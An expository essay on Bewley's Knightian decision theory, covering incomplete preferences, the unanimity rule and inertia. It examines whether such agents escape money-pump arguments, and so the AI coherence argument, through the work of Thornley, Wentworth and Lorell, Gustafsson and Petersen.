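# Bewley's Knightian decision theory and incomplete preferences in AI agents

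## Bewley's model: a decision maker who cannot rank every bet

Knightian decision theory is a model of choice for someone who does not know the probabilities of what may happen. The economist Truman Bewley introduced it in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 discussion paper of Yale's Cowles Foundation that *Decisions in Economics and Finance* published in 2002. He dropped the assumption, standard in the theory of rational choice, that a decision maker can compare any two options. He then added a rule that the decision maker takes up an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo.

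Economists have mostly applied the model to contracts and financial markets, but it also matters for a dispute about advanced AI. According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will come to act as an expected utility maximizer, because any other agent can end up worse off by its own standards. Bewley's decision maker is a good test case for this argument because it does not maximize expected utility. The model is also relevant to designing AI agents that let people shut them down, since one proposal relies on agents that have no preference between certain outcomes.

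### Preference, indifference and gaps

In the standard theory, an agent assigns each outcome a number called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Any two expected utilities can be compared, so for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists call this property completeness.

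John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, had doubts about completeness. In a passage quoted in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (Rigotti, 2001), they allow that a person may be unable to say either which of two alternatives he prefers or that the two are equally desirable. They thought this might even be the more realistic assumption.

A simple test distinguishes that condition from indifference. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo, and we add one dollar to the Oslo trip. If the agent was indifferent, it now prefers Oslo, because the dollar breaks an exact tie. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap rather than indifference. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that can survive a small improvement to one of the options.

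Preferences can have gaps for many reasons, but in Bewley's model they arise because the decision maker does not know the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, give car accidents and mortality as cases of risk, since their frequencies are fairly stable, and the bankruptcy of one particular firm as a case of uncertainty. Bewley's agent may have no odds at which it would bet on the bankruptcy. This departs from the standard reply to Knight, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. They held that the distinction makes no difference to a rational agent, because it can always find a probability by asking itself at what odds it would bet.

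### The unanimity rule

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann devised the model's formal setting in 1963. Exactly one of a set of states of the world is true, and the agent does not know which. An act assigns a lottery to each state. An act might, for example, give the agent a one-in-two chance of 100 dollars if the firm goes bankrupt and a one-in-ten chance if it does not. The lotteries have known probabilities, like a roulette wheel, and represent risk, while the states represent uncertainty because their probabilities need not be known. The agent can also mix acts. An equal mixture of acts f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's lottery or g's lottery for that state.

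Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, set out a version of Bewley's axioms one by one:

- Transitivity: an agent that finds f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, finds f at least as good as h.
- Monotonicity: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- Independence: mixing f and g with a third act h, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare.
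- Continuity: a weak preference that holds all along a sequence of mixtures also holds at its limit.
- Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some act to some other.
- Completeness for constant acts: the agent can compare any two acts that give the same lottery in every state.

The list differs from the standard one only in its last item, where Anscombe and Aumann require completeness for all acts. The restricted version ensures that gaps in the agent's preferences come only from lacking a view of how likely the outcomes are. The agent knows what it wants from every outcome, so it is not, as Gilboa and colleagues put it, a person who cannot decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

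From axioms of this kind Bewley derived a representation theorem, which Rigotti restates. There is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over the states, the agent's set of priors, such that the agent prefers f to g if and only if

E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f when p gives the probabilities of the states. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two admissible distributions is also admissible. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every admissible distribution. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compare this unanimity rule to a panel of experts, one for each distribution, in which every expert has a veto.

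A little geometry shows why axioms that never mention probability imply a set of probabilities. We can write each act as a list of utilities, one per state, and subtract g's list from f's. Under independence, only this difference matters. As Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) explain in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, there is a fixed cone of differences, and the agent finds f at least as good as g exactly when f minus g lies in the cone. By transitivity, the sum of two differences in the cone is also in the cone, so the cone is convex. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each consisting of the differences whose weighted sum, for some list of weights, is not negative. Monotonicity excludes negative weights. Scaled to add up to one, each list of weights is a probability distribution over the states, and together these distributions are the set of priors. If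 preferences were complete, the cone would contain either each difference or its negative, so it would have to be a single half-space, which leaves a single prior and ordinary expected utility.

A larger set therefore means that the agent perceives more uncertainty and can rank fewer pairs of acts. If the set contains every possible distribution, the agent prefers one act to another only if the first is better in every state.

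Versions of the theorem differ in details that occasionally matter. Bewley starts from strict preference and assumes a finite set of states and priors that give every state positive probability. Gilboa and colleagues start from "at least as good as" and allow priors that give a state zero probability. In their version, an act can count as strictly better if it is better under some priors and equal under the rest.

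### Inertia

The axioms don't determine what the agent does when it must choose between two acts and the unanimity rule ranks neither above the other. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, distinguish two reasons for choosing an option. It may be maximal, meaning that nothing else on the menu is preferred to it, or optimal, meaning that it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. When preferences are complete, the two are equivalent. When preferences are incomplete, a finite menu always has a maximal option but may have no optimal one, and it often has several maximal options that the agent cannot rank against each other.

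Bewley resolves this by assuming inertia, which means the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) gives the combined rule that the decision maker leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff according to all the distributions. Gilboa and colleagues point out that criminal law works in a similar way. A court that can prove neither guilt nor innocence still has to release or convict, so it returns the default verdict of "not guilty".

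Inertia is a separate assumption because it concerns behavior, and the preferences would be the same without it. Suppose two agents with the same utility function and the same set of priors are offered an act that neither can compare with what it already has. If one accepts and the other declines, neither has chosen a less preferred option or broken an axiom. Rigotti therefore treats inertia as a "behavioral statement" and even calls it somewhat arbitrary. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, derives an attachment to the status quo from a different choice rule for incomplete preferences, along with a tendency to put off choosing.

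Inertia therefore needs a separate argument. According to a review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the paper's central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley presents three versions of the assumption. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, gives one motive for inertia, which is that an agent with incomplete preferences could otherwise make a series of inconsistent decisions. A stronger claim is that inertia keeps the agent from trading its way into a sure loss.

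Another practical difficulty is that someone has to specify the status quo. Rigotti describes it as the agent's planned behavior and admits that it can be hard to define in abstract settings, which may be one reason economists have found the model difficult to apply. In a job negotiation, the natural candidate is whatever the worker would do without the job, and in a market it is what each trader already owns. The Reserve Bank paper notes that inertia also gives no guidance when several alternatives beat the status quo but not one another.

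Some evidence supports inertia as a description of how people behave. Rigotti cites a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, which found a marked bias toward the status quo in hypothetical investment decisions. He also cites a later study of retirement savers, almost half of whom made no change to their portfolios in nine years, although the returns on stocks and bonds changed drastically. The retirement study is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who are busy or forgetful would also leave their portfolios alone.

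### Two bets

Suppose an agent's priors put the probability p of some event E anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and its utility is money. Bet X pays 10 if E happens and costs 9 if it does not, so its expected value is 10p − 9(1 − p), or 19p − 9, which rises from −1.4 to 2.4 across the interval. Bet Y has the payoffs reversed, so its expected value is 10 − 19p, which falls from 2.4 to −1.4. The agent starts with nothing and receives only one offer. Because expected value is linear in p, checking the two ends of the interval is enough.

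| Offer | Expected value at p = 0.4 | Expected value at p = 0.6 | Bewley's agent, starting with nothing | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet X | −1.4 | 2.4 | refuses | −1.4 |
| Bet X plus 1 dollar | −0.4 | 3.4 | refuses | −0.4 |
| Bet Y | 2.4 | −1.4 | refuses | −1.4 |
| Fair coin toss between X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | accepts | 0.5 |

The agent refuses both X and Y when each is offered alone. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would accept at least one of them. X has a positive expected value when p is above 9/19 (about 0.474), and Y has one when p is below 10/19 (about 0.526), so every value of p makes at least one of the bets favorable.

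The agent refuses X because it cannot rank X against having nothing, not because it is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would accept X plus a dollar, but this agent turns that down too. It would accept X only if more than $1.40 were added, and would prefer having nothing only if more than $2.40 were taken away, so the range over which it has no preference is $3.80 wide. If the agent narrowed its probabilities to between 0.45 and 0.55, the range would shrink to $1.90, and with a single probability it would disappear.

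The agent is not indifferent between X and Y, even though they have the same range of expected values, because the unanimity rule compares acts prior by prior. Y's expected value is 3.8 higher than X's at p = 0.4 and 3.8 lower at p = 0.6. Comparing prior by prior also means that the agent prefers X plus a dollar to X, although their ranges overlap almost entirely. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a more cautious agent who prefers an act only if its worst expected value exceeds the other's best. That agent could not rank X plus a dollar against X.

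Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, is the main rival to Bewley's model and starts from the same set of priors. The agent scores each act by its lowest expected utility over the set, shown in the last column of the table, and picks the act with the highest score. The maxmin agent also refuses X and Y, since −1.4 is less than 0. Whenever the status quo is a sure amount, it accepts the same offers as Bewley's agent, because the lowest expected utility exceeds a fixed number exactly when all the expected utilities do.

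The preferences behind those choices are quite different, though. The maxmin agent gives every act a numerical score, so it can rank every pair. It is indifferent between X and Y, and adding a dollar to X breaks the tie. But it gives up part of independence, because it strictly prefers a coin toss between X and Y to either one. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 whether or not E happens. Bewley's agent also accepts the toss when it starts with nothing, but its preferences satisfy independence and are incomplete, so it cannot rank the toss against X or against Y.

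The two agents choose differently once the status quo is itself uncertain. Suppose both already hold X and can give it up for free. The maxmin agent gives it up, since 0 is better than −1.4. Bewley's agent keeps it, because at p = 0.6 the bet is worth 2.4. Bewley's agent therefore refuses X when it has nothing but keeps X when it already holds it, with no change in its preferences.

Gilboa and colleagues connect the models by describing a decision maker with two rankings: an incomplete one for judgments she could defend to any reasonable person, and a complete one for the choices she has to make anyway. Suppose the complete ranking never contradicts the incomplete one, and always favors a sure thing over an uncertain act that she cannot show to be at least as good. Then the incomplete ranking follows the unanimity rule and the complete one follows maxmin, both with the same set of priors.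 They concede that the preference for sure things is extreme. For example, suppose an act is worth 1 in every state except one, where it is worth slightly less than zero, and the agent's set of priors includes every distribution. A maxmin agent would prefer a sure zero to this act. By the equivalence above, Bewley's agent would also choose zero if that were its status quo, so the objection applies to inertia as much as to maxmin.

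### Choice over time and trade in markets

Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, extends the theory from single choices to plans that unfold over many periods. The usual tool for such problems is dynamic programming, which breaks a long plan into a chain of one-period decisions, and Bewley develops an analogue that he calls maxmin programming. He counts a plan as maximal if the agent prefers no other plan to it. This is a modest standard, and in certain circumstances the agent can meet it with a finite calculation in each period. That calculation ignores distant future states and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. Such a decision maker would look much like a satisficer, someone who settles for a good enough option and stops searching. To learn from new information, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Bastianello and colleagues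 report that its rankings before and after the information then agree with each other, but that using maxmin to fill the gaps in the later ranking can lead the agent to regret its earlier choice.

In markets, inertia can stop trade. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, put Bewley's agents into a model economy and found a whole range of possible equilibrium prices instead of the usual few, as well as conditions under which nobody trades certain assets. Dana and Riedel consider two people whose incomes fluctuate in opposite directions, so they could cancel every fluctuation by sharing. Part of the fluctuation is risk and part is Knightian uncertainty. Maxmin agents insure each other fully against both. Bewley's agents always insure against the risk, but once the uncertainty passes a threshold, full insurance is no longer compatible with inertia, and there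 is an equilibrium in which they don't trade the uncertain part. Each person has some optimistic prior under which the uncertain income is worth keeping, just as p = 0.6 justifies keeping bet X. Bewley (1989), in *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, applies similar reasoning to new businesses, which he expects to come from individual investors with unusually little aversion to uncertainty. New kinds of insurance should be even harder to launch, because a market needs many people to overcome their aversion and enter.

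## Trading from a status quo: no sure losses, but missed gains

Inertia can make two of Bewley's agents turn down full insurance that they could have provided each other. The coherence argument depends on whether incomplete preferences also make a single agent worse off, and by enough that advanced AI systems will not have them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing in 2023 as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

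1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. This covers both sure losses, where the agent prefers what it started with to what it ends with, and missed gains, where it prefers another result it could have reached. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and gives a narrower version that mentions only sure losses. The difference matters for Bewley's agent, which avoids sure losses but can miss gains. Bales supports the second premise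 by noting that developers will probably work hard to make AI systems competent, and that a system others can exploit is less competent.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley rejects the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief, not preferences.

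The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to the result the argument requires. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with one axis for its utility in each set of circumstances. If the agent can randomize, the points fill a convex region. An undominated policy lies on the upper edge of this region, where a straight line can touch it, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities. But the plot requires a utility for every result, which already assumes that the agent can compare the results. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

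A commenter called habryka replied to Thornley's post that completeness is reasonable to assume, and challenged him to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and does not seem very dumb. Another commenter suggested a few. A system might have incomplete preferences because comparing every pair of options would take too much computation, or because it copies the gaps in human values. Developers might also train a system to do nothing in situations unlike its training, so that it would always take the default there and behave much like Bewley's agent.

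A better reply is to argue for completeness instead of assuming it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) does this with sequences of trades that exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) lists Bewley's 1986 model among the theories with such preferences. Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about AI systems. Whether he is right still matters a lot because, as Thornley notes, his money pumps for the other axioms presuppose completeness. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, but he rejects the coherence argument because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity.

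### Two sequences of trades

Suppose an agent holds A and has a preferential gap between A and B. Let A- be a slightly worse version of A and A+ a slightly better one, with the agent also having a gap between B and each of these. In the souring sequence, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, someone offers the agent B for A and then A- for B. In the sweetening sequence, the second offer is A+ for B.

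For example, let A be having nothing and B be bet X, which pays 10 if E happens and costs 9 if it does not. In the souring sequence, the agent can take X for free and then pay a dollar to be rid of it. In the sweetening sequence, it can take X for free and then receive a dollar for giving it up. The bet's expected value ranges from −1.4 to 2.4 across the agent's priors, so the agent cannot rank it against losing a dollar, having nothing or gaining a dollar.

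An agent that chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference could accept both trades in the souring sequence and end up a dollar poorer with nothing in return. Accepting each trade would be consistent with its preferences, though not required by them.

Inertia prevents a sure loss. Suppose the agent starts with x₀, accepts n trades and ends with xₙ. It accepts a trade only if it prefers the new holding to the old one, so it prefers x₁ to x₀, x₂ to x₁, and so on up to xₙ. Strict preference is transitive, so it prefers xₙ to x₀. For a sure loss it would also have to prefer x₀ to xₙ, and then it would prefer x₀ to itself, which is impossible. If it accepts no trades, it keeps x₀. By the unanimity rule, each accepted trade raises expected utility under every prior, so the whole series cannot lower it under any of them.

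This works even if the agent foresees none of the offers. But its utilities and priors must stay the same during the trading, and its holdings must change only when it accepts a trade. Someone who could replace the agent's A with B and then B with A- without asking would leave it worse off, and inertia would then make it keep A- unless somebody offered it something better.

New information can change any agent's preferences between trades. The danger arises when an agent knows in advance that it will abandon a particular preference whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson prove that this happens to agents with complete preferences that dislike unknown probabilities, such as the maxmin agent. Take a fair coin and a proposition U whose probability is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The maxmin agent would rather bet on heads than on U, and would also rather bet against heads than against U. It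 then learns whether "the coin landed heads" and U have the same truth value. If they do, a bet on heads pays exactly what a bet on U pays, so the agent loses both preferences. If they don't, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet against heads pays the same as a bet on U, so the agent can't keep both preferences. Any preference it loses in the second case is also lost in the first, so it loses that preference whatever it learns, and Elga and Gustafsson use this to construct a money pump.

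Bewley's agent starts with neither preference, because the bet on U is better than the bet on heads under some of its priors and worse under others. More generally, suppose the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior and would find g at least as good as f after either piece of news. Then g's expected utility is already at least as high as f's under every prior, so the agent cannot prefer f now.

### What inertia costs

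In the sweetening sequence the agent refuses X, so nobody offers it the dollar, and it ends with nothing when it could have had A+. Thornley makes the same point in a footnote about a rule for AI agents, which is to trade only for something the agent strictly prefers to its current option. That is Bewley's inertia, with the current holding as the status quo, although Thornley's post does not mention Bewley. (A commenter on the post does cite Bewley's paper.)

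But incompleteness only partly explains the gain missed in the sweetening sequence. An agent with complete preferences can also miss it if it is shortsighted and considers only one trade at a time. For example, a shortsighted expected utility maximizer that thinks E has a probability of 0.45 values X at −0.45, so it refuses X and misses the dollar too.

Bet Y reverses bet X's payoffs, so an agent that holds both gets 10 − 9 = 1 whatever happens. Yet Bewley's agent, if it judges each bet alone, refuses both and gets nothing. It would refuse Y even if it already held X, because by independence only the difference Y makes counts, and that difference is good under some priors and bad under others. A shortsighted expected utility maximizer avoids this mistake because it always accepts at least one of the two bets. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* gives a geometric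 version, in which a mixture of two gambles beats the status quo although neither gamble does alone.

Thornley's objection to the Complete Class Theorem is also weaker here, because Bewley's agent can rank any two outcomes once it knows the state. It therefore has a utility for every outcome, and we can plot each policy by its utility in each state. Refusing both bets gives (0, 0) and accepting both gives (1, 1), so refusing both is dominated, and no probability of E makes it the best policy. The objection is stronger for agents that cannot rank some outcomes, such as the person in Thornley's example who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album.

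Bewley's agent doesn't maximize expected utility, yet nobody can trade it into a guaranteed loss. It is therefore a counterexample to the coherence argument as Bales states it, but not yet to the broader version, which also counts missed gains.

### When the status quo is a plan

So far the agent's status quo has been whatever it holds. Suppose instead that the status quo is a whole plan, initially "refuse everything", and that the agent knows which offers are coming. The agent now compares whole plans and switches only to one it prefers to the status quo.

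| Offers, starting with nothing | Ends with, judging one trade at a time | Ends with, judging whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Take X, then pay 1 to be rid of it | 0 | 0 |
| Take X, then receive 1 for giving it up | 0 | 1 |
| Take X, then take Y and keep both | 0 | 1 |

The agent's preferences and its rule are the same in both columns. In the last row, accepting both bets is worth 1 under every prior, so the agent prefers this plan to refusing everything. It still cannot rank accepting X alone against having nothing.

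The plan also has to remain the status quo after the agent has started on it. Suppose the agent takes the bet X, planning to sell it for a dollar, but then treats X as its status quo. It cannot rank the dollar against X, so it keeps X. It hasn't suffered a sure loss, but it misses the certain dollar that was its reason for taking the bet.

The agent need not be certain that Y will be offered later. Suppose Y will be offered after X with a known probability q, whether or not E happens, and the agent is considering a plan to take X now and Y if it is offered. The plan is worth −1.4 + 2.4q at p = 0.4 and 2.4 − 1.4q at p = 0.6. The agent adopts the plan only if both values are positive, which requires q to be above 7/12, or about 0.58.

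The difficulty of specifying the status quo therefore matters for missed gains, because we cannot predict whether the agent ends with 0 or 1 until we know whether its status quo is a holding or a plan. It matters much less for sure losses, because the proof that the agent avoids them works for either kind of status quo, provided that the agent changes its status quo only by accepting something it prefers.

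### Wentworth's committee

The best-known agent of this kind in AI safety is from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines an agent that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but between those two keeps whichever it already has. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, because it is not indifferent between the two and will not swap back and forth. Wentworth models it as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so one of them vetoes any swap between the two.

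Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, and the agent prefers one option to another when it has higher utility for every member. A finite committee is enough if there are finitely many options. His main real-world example is a financial market, where traders accept only changes that make none of them worse off. Nobody can exploit the market, but economists have shown that in general it has no single utility function.

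Wentworth does not mention Bewley, but their models have the same structure. Bewley's agent is a committee whose members share a utility function but disagree about probabilities, while the members of Wentworth's committee disagree about what they want. Wentworth left out uncertainty, and he described whether a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent an agent facing uncertainty as a wide-open problem. Bewley's theorem had answered part of that question in 1986, although it starts from axioms about preference rather than the assumption that nobody can exploit the agent.

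### The case for dropping the vetoes

Four years later, John Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, because the committee's members could all do better by signing a contract.

In one example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

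A simpler version of their set-up shows the gain. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the pair has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| Who gives up the veto | Possible results, equally likely | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| John only | anchovy either way | 3 | 1 |
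| David only | mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Both members gain if they both give up their vetoes, because the chance of anchovy stays at one half and the chance of mushroom shifts to pepperoni. But each does better by keeping his own veto whatever the other does, so they need a binding contract. After signing it, the committee behaves as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

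If the situations are not equally likely, the contract can include randomness. Suppose the mushroom situation has a probability of 0.8. A contract without randomness would then give John anchovy instead of mushroom too often. If he gives up his veto only a quarter of the time, the chance of anchovy is again unchanged and each of them gains 0.2. Wentworth and Lorell extend this method to any case where a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either A or B. They conclude that such a system has an incentive to complete its preferences.

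They do not mention Bewley either, but the argument carries over to his agent. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether someone offers the agent X or Y, and the agent can commit beforehand to accepting whichever it is offered. Committing amounts to taking the fair coin toss between X and Y, which the agent prefers to having nothing, so it commits. It then accepts a bet it would otherwise have refused. The commitment changes only the agent's behavior toward these offers. Its preferences are as incomplete as before, and it still can't rank X against having nothing.

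The result is different if the agent is also unsure which offers to expect. Suppose the probability that X is the offer ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across its priors, independently of E. When that probability is 0.7 and p = 0.4, the commitment is worth −0.26, so the agent refuses to make it. Randomizing its acceptances does not help. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar problem when they note that their argument assumes John and David have the same beliefs about future offers. This is a serious limitation for Bewley's agent, whose preferences have gaps only because its priors differ.

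Thornley replied in the comments that the argument depends on a farsighted designer and a shortsighted agent. If the agent can foresee that taking B will lead to an offer of A+, it can plan for this without completing its preferences, for example by following what he calls the Caprice Rule. If it can't foresee the offer, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Someone or something else, such as a designer or a training process, would have to look ahead and complete its preferences for it. Wentworth and Lorell had already allowed for that possibility, but Thornley's point is that this differs from the original argument, in which advanced agents recognize and fix the problem themselves. A human designer who wanted an agent with incomplete preferences could also leave them incomplete.

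Thornley adds that even the designer gains only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a shortsighted agent must choose between A and B, and there are two equally likely cases. In the first, choosing B would have led to A+, so choosing A misses a gain. In the second, choosing A would have led to B+, so choosing B misses a gain. If the agent chooses A with probability r, its chance of missing a gain is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 whatever r is, so making the agent always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first case instead had probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, always choosing B would reduce the chance to 0.4. The pizza case meets Thornley's condition even though its two offers are equally likely, because both lie on the way from mushroom to pepperoni and no offers lead from anchovy through mushroom to a better anchovy pizza.

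Wentworth answered that foresight is not enough, because an agent can think carefully about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make. He also thinks small decision trees leave out most of the trades available in a real environment, and that rules for avoiding missed gains look better in such trees than they would in practice.

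## Planning rules that avoid losses and missed gains without complete preferences

An agent that picks arbitrarily whenever it cannot rank its options can end up worse off even if it knows which offers are coming. In Chang's souring sequence, which Johan Gustafsson discusses as a possible money pump for completeness, such an agent may swap A for B and then B for A-, which is slightly worse than A.

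In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The souring sequence is non-forcing because the agent may take the losing path but could decline either swap without acting against any of its preferences. An exploiter couldn't rely on the scheme, because an agent that makes the first swap and refuses the second has only traded A for B.

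To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson adds a requirement of precaution. He argues that if the agent makes both swaps, the first must be the mistake, because in the second the agent gives up B for A- and does not prefer B to A-. Whether the first swap was a mistake can't depend on what the agent does afterwards. He concludes that it is irrational to give up A for a choice between B and A-, even if the agent would go on to choose B.

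His forcing pump then works as follows, with bet X from earlier as the option the agent cannot rank. The agent has nothing and knows that it will receive these offers in order, until it accepts one:

1. Pay 50 cents.
2. Pay 1 dollar.
3. Take bet X for free.
4. Take bet X and pay 50 cents.

It could decline all four offers and lose nothing, but if it reasons backwards, it pays 50 cents at the first offer to avoid the later ones. It cannot rank the fourth offer against having nothing, so it might accept. Declining the third offer could therefore leave it with X minus 50 cents, which is worse than X, and could not lead to anything it prefers to X. Precaution requires it to accept the third offer. At the second offer, the choice is then between losing a dollar and having X, which it cannot rank, so it might pay the dollar. Declining the first offer could therefore cost it a dollar and could not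 lead to anything it prefers to losing 50 cents, so precaution requires it to pay the 50 cents.

Bewley's agent, whose status quo is having nothing, declines all four. The backward reasoning doesn't apply to it because that reasoning assumes Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's term for the principle that only the options still within reach affect what it is rational to choose. Under this assumption, an agent that has just turned down X when it was free has no reason to refuse X with a 50-cent charge.

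### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley rejects that assumption for AI agents. Posting as EJT, he proposes that an agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, an agent in the souring sequence that has given up A for B refuses A-. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused to pay 50 cents won't pay a dollar, and one that has refused X won't take X with a charge.

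He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account. Suppose it turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. It foresaw this choice and would have taken A if it strictly preferred A to both B and C, so there is at least one of them that it can choose without acting against its preferences.

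The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only by excluding the option it prefers, say B, and leaving it with C. But the policy excludes B only if the agent prefers A to B. Since the agent also prefers B to C, it prefers A to C by transitivity, and so prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts the previous step. The proof extends to larger decision trees.

The proof fails if the agent does not know what offers it will get. The agent might give up A expecting B, then find that it can choose only between two worse versions of A and has to break the policy. Thornley responds that the agent's lack of knowledge is then to blame, not its preferences.

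The policy also requires the agent to remember options it has turned down. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe an agent that swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A and starts again. It never picks an option worse than the available alternative, yet it loses ten cents a round. They suggest that making plans or considering past decisions might prevent the losses. Under Thornley's policy, an agent that remembers turning down A will not go back to A with ten cents less, so it keeps B+.

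Gustafsson considers a similar way out of the souring sequence and objects that, once A is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost. That may be a good objection to a theory of rationality, but it is a weaker reason to expect that advanced AI systems won't follow such a policy, since the policy prevents losses and, under Thornley's assumptions, never goes against the agent's preferences. The objection is open to dispute even for people. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) develops a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect.

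### From single options to whole plans

Thornley's policy doesn't prevent missed gains. In the sweetening sequence, the policy allows an agent to keep A and never get A+, because the agent has not chosen anything worse than an option it turned down.

His Caprice Rule deals with this by comparing whole sequences of trades. It treats the agent as having several utility functions, like the members of Wentworth's committee. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a final outcome that scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. For Bewley's agent, the expected utilities under its different priors can serve as the utility functions. If the agent can take the bet X and then sell it for a dollar, it rules out refusing X, because a dollar is better than nothing under every prior. So it takes X, and may then keep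 it or sell it.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, the agent first discards every option to which it strictly prefers another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The second step matters only if preferences are not transitive. Bewley's agent has transitive preferences, so the first step already removes anything exactly as good as a discarded option.

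Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker: among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent must not pick one that was worse than another plan at an earlier stage. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His results depend on how the agent plans:

- A naive chooser picks an acceptable plan at each step without asking whether it will later stick to it. With Dynamic Strong Maximality it is invulnerable when there are no chance events. If there are chance events, their probabilities must not depend on what the agent plans to do after them.
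- A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. Where several later choices are possible, it solves the problem separately for each and compares the solutions. Bradley's rule alone does not make this agent invulnerable, but Dynamic Strong Maximality does, even if the probabilities depend on its later plans.
- A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to deviate. Petersen omits the proof for this case because such an agent never carries out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

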